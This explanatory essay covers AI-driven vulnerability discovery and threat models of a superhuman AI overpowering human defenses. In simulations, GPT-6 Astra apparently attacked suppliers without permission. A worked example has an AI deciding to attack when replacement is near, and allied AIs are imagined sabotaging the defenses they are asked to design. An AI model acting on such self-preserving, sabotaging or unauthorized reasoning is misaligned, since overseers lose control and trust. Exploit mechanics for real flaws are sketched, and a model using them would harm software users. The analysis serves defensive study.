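While a flaw is still secret, outsiders can't check a researcher's claim to have found it. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a one-way hash of each report, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. Once the report is published, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

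### How long a flaw stays secret

Some people who find flaws never tell the maker. RAND, an American policy research organization, got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analyzed the collection and found that about 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public. The flaws and their exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). So an attacker could spend about three weeks building an exploit and then use it for years.

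The lifetimes varied widely. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter stayed undisclosed for more than 9.5 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

People often cite the study for how rarely two searchers find the same flaw. G5 Cyber Security's *Zero-Day Facts of Life Revealed in RAND Study* reports that after one year, someone else had found 5.7% of a stockpile. This can't be a steady rate for the whole collection, because at 5.7% a year, about 92% of the flaws would still be secret after 1.51 years, but only 75% were.

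Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and perhaps unusual. The study also measured how often flaws became public, not how often a rival spy agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret too. Critics of secret stockpiles want to know the second rate, but nobody outside the agencies can measure it.

### The zero-days that attackers used

Google counts the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited before a patch was available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 for 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the 100 for 2023. The counts change as people discover old attacks. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) had put that year's total at 97.

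Attackers mostly used familiar kinds of flaw, which Charrier and colleagues describe as "known, yet prolific, problems". About 35% were memory errors. In others, a program treated a visitor's text as a command or failed to check who was making a request.

One Android flaw came closer to being new. An attacker who had taken over Chrome's renderer could send the phone a notification containing a packed object of a type that Android should never have unpacked. Unpacking it let the attacker run code with the system's privileges. Charrier and colleagues think this class of flaw, and this way of reaching it, may not have been publicly known before, but they had seen attackers exploit already-patched flaws by the same route. The underlying mistake was also an ordinary memory error.

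These figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Charrier and colleagues expect the figures to undercount attacks on poorly monitored network-edge equipment. An attack of an unknown class would probably be even easier to miss.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

It may seem impossible to estimate how much remains undiscovered, but for some purposes a simple method works. Suppose researchers have sorted 1,000 vulnerabilities by class, and 12 of the classes have only one member each. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next vulnerability will belong to a class not yet on the list is

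12 / 1,000 = 1.2%.

We can see why by imagining that one of the 1,000 finds, picked at random, came last. It would have been the first of its class only if no other find belonged to that class, which is true of 12 of the 1,000. The next find should belong to a new class about as often, and the researchers can estimate this without knowing how many classes exist.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the German Enigma code during the Second World War. *STADS* (2018), by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, applies it to *fuzzing*, in which a tester feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme treats each test as an animal a biologist caught, and each kind of program behavior as a species.

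Suppose a tester has run 10 million inputs without a crash and has seen 50 kinds of behavior exactly once each. The chance that the next input produces a new kind is about 50 in 10 million, or 5 in a million. A crash would be a new kind of behavior, so the chance that the next input causes one is no higher than that. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this upper bound, which helps a tester decide when to stop testing.

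Small samples can make the estimate misleading. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/*n* for *n* finds. For 1,000 finds, this guarantees only that the typical error is below about 3 percentage points, which is more than the 1.2% estimate. *STADS* adds that the method seems to perform close to the best of its kind in practice.

### A different searcher

The estimate applies to the next find by the same searcher looking in the same way. If biologists catch 1,000 fish in a wide-meshed net, they can estimate how often that net will bring up a new species. If they switch to a fine mesh, most of the next catch could belong to new species, because small fish swam through the old net.

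Something like this happened with FFmpeg, a program that many video services use and people have fuzzed heavily. A video frame can consist of several numbered slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame. But if an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is number 65,535, the same as "no slice". FFmpeg then treats a nonexistent part of the picture as real and writes outside its memory.

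A random video is very unlikely to have 65,536 slices in one frame, so an estimate that more fuzzing would seldom find anything new could have been accurate. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's AI model, found the 16-year-old flaw anyway, because it can read the code and work out what would break it.

Similarly, nobody could have estimated the chance of Rowhammer from a list of programming mistakes compiled before 2014, because the people who compiled such lists were reading code, not testing memory chips.

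### What Mythos Preview found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for software flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model about a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and interesting.

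The oldest flaw was 27 years old and let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps left by data lost in transit. The system crashes if a single message from the other computer both removes the only gap on the list and adds a new one. This requires a number in the message to be low enough to come before the gap and also higher than any received so far.

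That can happen because the numbers are 32 bits long and start again from zero after reaching their maximum. OpenBSD compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which gives the wrong answer if they are about 2^31 apart. It had also failed to check that this number was within the expected range, so an attacker could send one that passed both tests.

The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

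Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and, without human help, wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of a file server.

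Linux's layered defenses held up better. Mythos Preview found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it had not exploited any of them after several thousand scans. It did gain full control when it started from an ordinary user's account, in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. Carlini and colleagues conclude that hard barriers remain useful, but that defenses that work by making an attack tedious may become much weaker. The undocumented chip layouts that slow down Rowhammer attackers are one such defense.

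### How much of this have others confirmed?

Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check the model's findings in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the model and related models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the rate may differ for the rest.

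Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is more skeptical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he compared severity ratings for findings that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. He also notes that of five flaws reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

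Garrity doubts the high confirmation rate too, partly because Anthropic's public list had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the ratings because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, an entry also counts as withdrawn if someone edits its details and it gets a new hash.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds too much information for others to judge its claims. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

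The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. It was the first model to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, and AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three.

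These test networks were small and had no active defenders, and the attacker started with access to them. The tests measured whether a model could carry out a long attack, which is a different skill from finding an unknown flaw. But the GPT-5.5 result partly supports Schneier, and it means defenders can't rely on one company's caution to keep such abilities from attackers.

### OpenAI's Critical level

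On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at this level even while a model is still in development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
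- It can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the first condition. In tests led by experts, Astra built an exploit that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In another test, on recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found and used two unreported flaws that weren't part of the test. The announcement contains no example of a strategy that security researchers would find new.

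In a separate evaluation with OpenAI, the AI testing company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). AISI (2026) found that in simulations Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This behavior is worrying, but the SolarWinds intruders had already attacked through a supplier.

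### New flaws of old classes

Nothing published by early November 2026 shows that an AI has found a new class of vulnerability. At that time, Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 public records from CVE, a shared catalog of known flaws. Of these, 65 are labeled as memory errors, and most of the others have equally familiar labels, such as injected database commands or faulty login checks. One is labeled "other", but its title also describes a memory error.

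Eight of the familiar labels appear only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next record has a label new to the list is 8/95, or about 8%. But a label new to the list can still describe a well-known kind of flaw. One of those eight is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to send his code to other visitors, and web programmers have known about it for decades.

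The labels are imperfect evidence. An engineer in 2014 who had only these to choose from might have filed Rowhammer as an out-of-bounds write. The 95 records also cover a small fraction of the findings. Carlini and colleagues had concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically, so they would mainly find errors of that kind.

The nearest case is probably the OpenBSD flaw. A missing range check, a comparison that fails for distant numbers and a write to an empty list are all familiar mistakes, but together they allowed an apparently impossible condition to occur. Spectre also combined familiar parts, but it revealed a cause shared by most modern processors, while the OpenBSD combination affects one piece of code in one operating system.

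Mythos Preview also finds *logic flaws*, where the code runs without error but doesn't do what its designers intended. This ability could matter more for finding new classes. For instance, it recognizes that a login page should admit only authorized users, and looks for ways it admits others. Fuzzers are bad at finding these flaws because the program never crashes. An AI that can compare a system's purpose with its behavior doesn't need a list of known classes, so the lack of new classes so far is weak evidence that there will be none.

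### Who gains from better searching?

Anthropic expects defenders to gain in the long run. They can search their own code before releasing it, and when they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it against the new version. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Anthropic is encouraged by what happened with earlier search tools, in its case fuzzing. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Companies that scanned their own code with another Anthropic model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

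Attackers may have the advantage because they need only one flaw that still works, while defenders have to find and repair them all. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to figures copied by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

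Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. After they publish a patch, somebody still has to install it. Many systems get patches late, and some, such as an old router whose maker has gone out of business, never get them.

Each repair helps more when a program has fewer flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, an attacker secretly knows ten of them, and defenders fix 500 chosen at random. On average, the attacker loses half a flaw. If the program had only 600 flaws, the attacker would lose about eight from the same number of repairs.

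Defenders can estimate the total number of flaws from how many flaws two searches have in common. If each search finds 200 flaws and ten are the same, the second search found 5% of the flaws the first one found. If it also found 5% of all the flaws, there are about 4,000. The low rate of rediscovery that RAND found therefore suggests that there are many flaws.

Different groups in 2026 do sometimes find the same flaw. VulnCheck mentions one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Frequent overlap could mean that flaws are running out. But AI models may also find the same flaws because they search in similar ways, just as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes. The calculation would then underestimate the supply of flaws.

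Suppose a company scans a new program with the best AI available and fixes every flaw it finds before release. An attacker with the same AI will probably find few flaws, but one with a better AI may still find many, even though the company's last scan found none.

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview first to about 50 partners, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. This head start helps only if defenders get the better model first and have time to use it. It wouldn't help against an AI that searches for flaws on its own behalf and does so better than any model the defenders have.

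## Which conditions of computer security hold for a civilization

A company that loses to an attacker with a better AI can usually recover. It can hire investigators, install clean software and learn from what happened, while the rest of the world carries on as before. A civilization that loses to a superhuman inventor may have no one left to help it recover.

Security engineers depend on conditions like these so routinely that they seldom mention them. The table lists six, with a rough judgment on each.

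| Condition | In a computer network | For a civilization facing a superhuman inventor | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | Attacks are common and most victims survive them | Holds for weaker AIs, perhaps not for a serious attempt to take over | Patching and learning from attacks |
| Finders who disclose | Researchers report flaws to makers who can fix them | Holds for software, much less for bodies and institutions | Removing classes of flaw |
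| Designed boundaries | Engineers chose how the parts connect | Holds for some machines, not for society as a whole | Compartments and proofs |
| Power to stop and restore | Owners can disconnect machines and reload backups | Holds in part, and people could strengthen it | Assume breach |
| Bounded loss | The worst case is the end of a company | Fails if the attack can kill everyone | Recovery of any kind |
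| Attackers limited by cost and deterrence | Most want money or secrets and fear punishment | Depends on what the AI wants and what it could lose | Defenses that only make attacks tedious |

### Practice against weaker opponents

Teachers of MIT's computer security course tell students that nobody gets the threats and defenses right on the first try. Engineers design a system, watch how people attack it and revise their understanding of the threat. Rowhammer defenses developed this way, and each failure embarrassed the chip makers but killed no one.

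MIRI's *The Problem* argues that an AI capable of taking over would allow no such practice. People would have to solve many problems on the "first critical try", because some mistakes would kill everyone. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think people could make such an AI safe if they had enough do-overs, much as the pioneers of flight did.

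In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to win. If abilities grow gradually, each generation gives people practice for the next. MIRI replies that giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, can't show you whether they would abuse real power.

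That reply is stronger for questions about what an AI wants than for questions about how well a defense works. A motive can stay hidden in every test. But if a power company has a strong AI look for ways into its control room, the company will learn about some of them, as long as the AI reports what it finds.

### Flaws with no maker to tell

When researchers find a flaw in a browser, they can tell the maker, who can send out a patch within days. Biology has no equivalent of a maker who can do this. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls how scientists accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, much deadlier. Later work made it much deadlier even to vaccinated mice, and some people fear that a similar change would work on smallpox. A vaccine is somewhat like a patch, but vaccinating eight billion people takes much longer than updating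 a browser. Publishing such a discovery therefore helps attackers for much longer than publishing a browser flaw does.

Nielsen adds that if we can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, discovering it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. People who look for and report dangers can therefore cover surprises of the first and second degrees, but not attacks that rest on facts nobody knows. He also argues that whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on what people built beforehand. A germ that would kill one population may hardly affect another that is already immune. So general preparations can help even without a list of the discoveries to prepare for.

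### Boundaries, switches and backups

Engineers who divide a computer into compartments can consult the chip's manual and the operating system's source code, although Spectre showed that these are incomplete. No such documentation exists for a society, where a virus, a bank run and a rumor spread by different routes and nobody has listed all the routes. Compartments and proofs can still work for some machines within society that have designed boundaries, like the controller that accepts only eight commands.

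A company can disconnect a compromised server in minutes. Governments can switch off a rogue AI only if they know where it is running, and an AI may be able to copy itself in minutes too. MIRI expects a shutdown to become more costly as the economy comes to depend on AI. It wants governments to build an "off switch" in advance by tracking the hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and settling who can give the order. The switch might also help with lesser accidents, such as AIs stuck in a loop that floods the internet with traffic. It could therefore give governments part of the ability companies have to disconnect a compromised system quickly, though it would do little about an AI that had already moved to untracked hardware.

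Restoring from a backup requires someone to do it. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, points out that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. After wars and plagues that left survivors, people have rebuilt without anyone having planned it.

### What attackers have wanted so far

Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite having such poor security. They answered that criminals attack people in bulk, so an attack has to be profitable on average across all its targets.

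Suppose a bank lets customers reset their passwords by naming their first pet. A criminal spends $2 per customer searching for the name, succeeds with 1% of them and steals $100 each time. He earns $1 for every $2 he spends, so he gives up, and the customers stay safe even though the defense is weak. If an AI reduces the cost of the search to two cents, he earns $1 for every two cents he spends, and the defense fails without anyone inventing a new attack.

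The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* that society has done well despite its insecure computers, that the digital catastrophes people kept predicting haven't happened, and that improvised fixes have generally been good enough.

If these writers are right, computer security's good record is partly due to attackers' priorities. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a government that could black out a rival's cities has to consider retaliation. Criminals' preference for easier ways to make money may also explain why nobody is known to have used Rowhammer outside a laboratory.

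An attacker who wants total control would choose differently. He doesn't need each break-in to be profitable, because one success at the end would make up for all of them, and he doesn't need his victims to stay in business. Spending four days hammering a graphics card isn't worthwhile for a thief, but it would be a trivial effort for an AI that expects to take control of the world. Such an AI could also use the many flaws that criminals have ignored because they couldn't make money from them.

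Deterrence might still work on a superhuman AI, depending on how well it does without attacking. Suppose an AI's goals give it a score of 100 if it takes over, 80 if it keeps its present position and 0 if it tries to take over and people shut it down. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80%. An AI that scores only 10 by waiting, perhaps because its makers are about to replace it, gains by attacking at any chance above 10%. So a defense that stops one attack in three would deter the first AI but not the second. This assumes that both AIs weigh the odds this way and that a failed attack leads to a shutdown.

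### The case that humanity would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares think the odds would overwhelmingly favor the AI. Kraus quotes their comparison of the fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. They expect a superintelligence to think perhaps thousands of times faster than we do and to find strategies that rest on science we don't have, which is called strong cognitive uncontainability.

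MIRI asks readers to picture, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. People could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack from such an opponent and still have covered only a tiny fraction of what it could try. It could also prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to succeed.

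The cavalry would have noticed that they were losing, because they could see men fall and hear guns. Noticing wouldn't have helped, since they had nothing that could stop a tank. Defenders can contain an attack they don't understand by noticing it and disconnecting whatever it has reached, but only if they still have some way to act.

But the modern army in this comparison also has its tanks from the start. A single engineer sent back to 1825 with complete knowledge of tanks would need steel, fuel, machine tools and several years of other people's work before he had a working tank. A superhuman inventor would begin in a similar position, with knowledge far ahead of its equipment.

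Suppose a new weapon takes ten years of human thought and one year of experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as humans does the thinking in about nine hours, but the experiments still take a year. To finish in a month, the AI has to make the experiments twelve times faster, and thinking faster helps only if it leads to a way to speed them up.

MIRI accepts that testing would slow an AI down, but expects the AI to find shortcuts. Web programmers test several designs a day because tests are cheap, while engineers who build space probes plan carefully and use simulations so that they need fewer expensive tests. An AI that thinks very fast would find every test slow, so it would plan and simulate as the probe engineers do. It would also favor very small machines or engineered microbes, because it could run experiments with them much more quickly.

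Kraus agrees that these methods could produce very large speed-ups, but doubts that they make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. He also points out that the AI in the book's story has to get past many obstacles. AI companies could guard their models better, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI programs could check everything a more powerful model writes for signs of malice.

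Some people who worry about AI argue that better computer security wouldn't help. They reason that an AI as good at exploits as the rest of humanity combined could break anything people are likely to install widely, and that a weaker one probably couldn't kill everyone without human help. So there may be no AI that is both dangerous enough to matter and weak enough for better security to stop.

This argument treats security as a single level that everything in the world shares. But the controller at a waterworks can be much harder to compromise than the average office computer, because it has much less to do. The argument also assumes that the defenders have no comparable AI.

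### Defenders with AI of their own

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the world will face such an opponent soon. They expect AI to transform society over decades, which leaves time to adapt. They favor resilience and argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides about the essay, Narayanan writes that on readiness for catastrophic risks, "we have work to do but we're on track".

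AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes almost every step of this argument, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI resemble earlier inventions. It still says the argument's policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders can't safely slow down while attackers speed up.

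In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a case for defense that doesn't depend on slow progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly as they are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in our buildings.

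He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, each would then infect 0.83 on average, and the outbreak would die out.

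These factors multiply only if each defense works against the disease. If tests miss it, the reduction falls from 18-fold to 6-fold, each patient infects 2.5 others, and the outbreak grows. Buterin therefore also wants sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment, which would make it much harder for a disease to reach everyone unnoticed. Like other anomaly detectors, these sensors would need to produce few enough false alarms that people keep paying attention.

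Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in computer security, because once everyone has good AI bug-finders, developers can find bugs before they release the code. He expects flaws to remain in software that isn't critical and where people's intentions are hard to describe, but he thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep us alive. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code for those systems, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes.

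He doesn't promise that people would win such a war easily. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI already in a powerful position, as in the example where waiting scores 80. His defenses also depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and they must not all be puppets of the leading AI. That AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once. It also must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

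### Whose side the defensive AI is on

Kokotajlo (2025), who led *AI 2027*, replied to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But he points out that in the scenario's bad ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people have no loyal AI to put in charge of the sensors. He also fears that defenders whose AI is six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of something they hadn't or sabotage their preparations.

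Other people in the discussion disagreed about how much six months matters. Tom Davidson thought that defenders could tolerate such a gap, because it would take years to build the physical equipment for a takeover. Yudkowsky doubted that defenses would come first. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it before it was needed.

Abram Demski pointed out that, in the scenario, all the best AIs are allied with one another and people would have to ask those same AIs to design the defenses. The AIs could fail to produce the defense that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. He added that even thousands of AI companies might not help if they all trained their models with similar methods on similar data. This is again the danger of common-cause failure, except that the models could all be disloyal for the same reason,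 rather than all containing the same bug.

Davidson suggested that a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had left out a great idea that the experts listed, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about which missing ideas mattered, so the AI could generously fund many defenses and still neglect the few that would work. Davidson's check is worth having against an AI of roughly human ability, but if the AI knows much more science than the experts, its most important omission may be something that no expert would think to list.

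Buterin agrees that defense is unrealistic if one AI gets very far ahead of the rest, and concludes that people should stop any single AI from doing so. He also favors slowing down superintelligence. So he and his critics disagree more about whether anyone can prevent one AI from getting that far ahead than about what would happen afterward.

### Laws and markets as systems to hack

An AI could weaken the institutions meant to stop it without breaking into computers. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. By this definition, people can hack tax codes, markets and elections as well as computers. He compares tax lawyers to hackers who search every line of a program for flaws.

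A famous tax trick, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", exploits the way several countries' laws interact. Each country wrote its own law, and no one designed the combination. A company using the trick moves its profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to a place with little or no tax.

Governments are slow to repair such flaws. A 2017 American tax law accidentally raised the tax on benefits for the children of dead service members, which gave some families surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress took two years to fix it. Tax officials can act faster when they only need to issue a ruling. In the last days of 2017, they settled a question about prepaying property taxes.

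Schneier also writes in *When AIs Start Hacking* that an AI can't start looking for a new hack until people have formalized the rules of its environment, set a goal and given it feedback on how well it is doing. Unlike chess, most of society is too ambiguous to meet these conditions, which Schneier considered a near-term defense.

The systems of 2026 have removed much of that defense. Claude Mythos Preview could search for flaws from a one-paragraph prompt in plain English, without formalized rules. In 2021 most examples of AI hacking came from simulated environments, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's real systems.

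Feedback still matters. Mythos Preview could check its guesses by running the program, but an AI can't try a thousand versions of a tax scheme on a real court. It could test them on a simulated judge, but it would learn only how well they work on the simulation. This suggests that markets, where a trader can see the result of an order in a fraction of a second, are more exposed than courts, which may take years to decide. Constitutions should be even harder to search for loopholes by trial and error.

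Ambiguity has always had drawbacks as well as benefits. Schneier notes that systems governed by flexible norms have more loopholes than those with rigid rules, because flexible norms leave more room for interpretation. These loopholes were hard for machines to search for when machines couldn't read the norms, but language models can read them.

Schneier expects AI hackers to help defenders in the long run, because legislators could use them to find loopholes before a law takes effect. During the transition, old rules would remain exposed, and he recommends resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. He was writing about specialized AI and set superintelligence aside as probably decades away, but his argument is still relevant to whether a civilization has the power to stop an attack. If a government needs two years to correct a mistake that nobody defends, an AI with good lawyers could probably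 delay the government's response for some time.

### An unknown attack on a power grid

Suppose a country's power grid has five regions joined by long-distance lines. One evening, an attacker makes millions of electric car chargers switch on and off in a particular rhythm. The rhythm confuses the *protective relays*, devices that are supposed to disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Some relays disconnect healthy power plants, while others fail to disconnect overloaded transformers. The lights go out, and nobody had ever described a way to fool relays like this. (The details are invented, and since a person could write them down, the attack is at most a second-degree surprise.)

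The power company had separated its control computers from the internet, but the attacker never accessed them. The chargers affect the relays through the electricity, which the grid is built to share. The company can still cut the lines between regions to stop the disturbance from spreading. Each region then has to match its own supply and demand within seconds. A region that generates 8 gigawatts and uses 10 has to cut off customers who use 2, or it will collapse too.

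Each transformer has three relays from different makers, but all three detect faults by the same published method, so the rhythm works against all of them. Some transformers also have a simple switch that disconnects them when they get too hot. The switch responds only to heat, so it works however the attacker caused the overload.

These switches determine how long recovery takes. If the country has 20 spare transformers and factories can supply 100 more a year, it can replace 15 burnt-out transformers from stock. If it loses 220, it has to wait two years for the last replacement, assuming the factories still have power.

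The blackout is easy to detect because everyone can see that the lights are off. To restart the grid, engineers begin with plants that can start without outside power, such as some hydroelectric dams, and connect customers a few at a time. If they reconnect the suburbs first, the chargers restart and the grid goes down again, but if they begin with hospitals and waterworks on lines with few chargers, those stay up. The engineers can then infer that something in people's homes is causing the blackout, and leave the homes disconnected until they find it.

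The methods of computer security would therefore work fairly well against a human attacker. Old equipment would be the weakest part. Zvi warns in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that AI will soon be able to attack every kind of system automatically, including outdated ones tied to critical infrastructure. The company can't update relays that predate software updates, but neighboring countries could send crews and spare parts while it replaces the worst of them.

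A superhuman AI could black out neighboring power grids on the same evening and prepare a different attack for the restart. It might also use the blackout as cover for something else. Engineers would then run out of spare parts, and perhaps time, while they still had good ideas to try.

On the other hand, a long blackout would also shut down the computers the AI runs on, unless it has its own power supply. It would therefore have a good reason to leave the grid working and quietly take control of it. The engineers would then have no blackout to warn them and would need some other way to notice, such as having people check the meters by hand.

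### What the disagreement turns on

The two sides could agree about the history of computer security and still disagree about superintelligence, because they differ about how large the AI's lead would be and how fast it would grow. If an AI is moderately better than people at most things, it still has to wait for experiments and deliveries, and people may recognize what it is building. If it can go from an idea to a working weapon in a week, defenders have little time to recognize the threat. Data on how much AI shortens real projects in chemistry and manufacturing would help more in estimating its lead than results on computer tasks, where tests are easy to run.

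Defenders also need a comparable AI that they can trust. Evidence from 2026 is mildly encouraging about whether they will have a comparable one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the first version of Mythos Preview at taking over a simulated company network, so no company had that ability to itself for long. But companies that keep pace with one another could all make the same mistake in training. Two equally capable AIs protect people from each other only if at least one is loyal or the two fail to cooperate.

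Whether people could survive a first attack depends partly on how many attempts the AI gets. Suppose each attempt at a takeover has a 2% chance of success. If the AI can make 100 independent attempts at once, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. But if it has to make them one at a time, and people shut it down after half of its failures, its overall chance is only

0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 4%.

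MIRI's argument that only one attack has to work fits the first case, and Buterin's hope of deterrence fits the second. Defenders can move the world toward the second case without knowing what any of the attacks will be, by making it harder to prepare many attacks in secret and by deciding in advance who will shut the AI down after the first attack fails.
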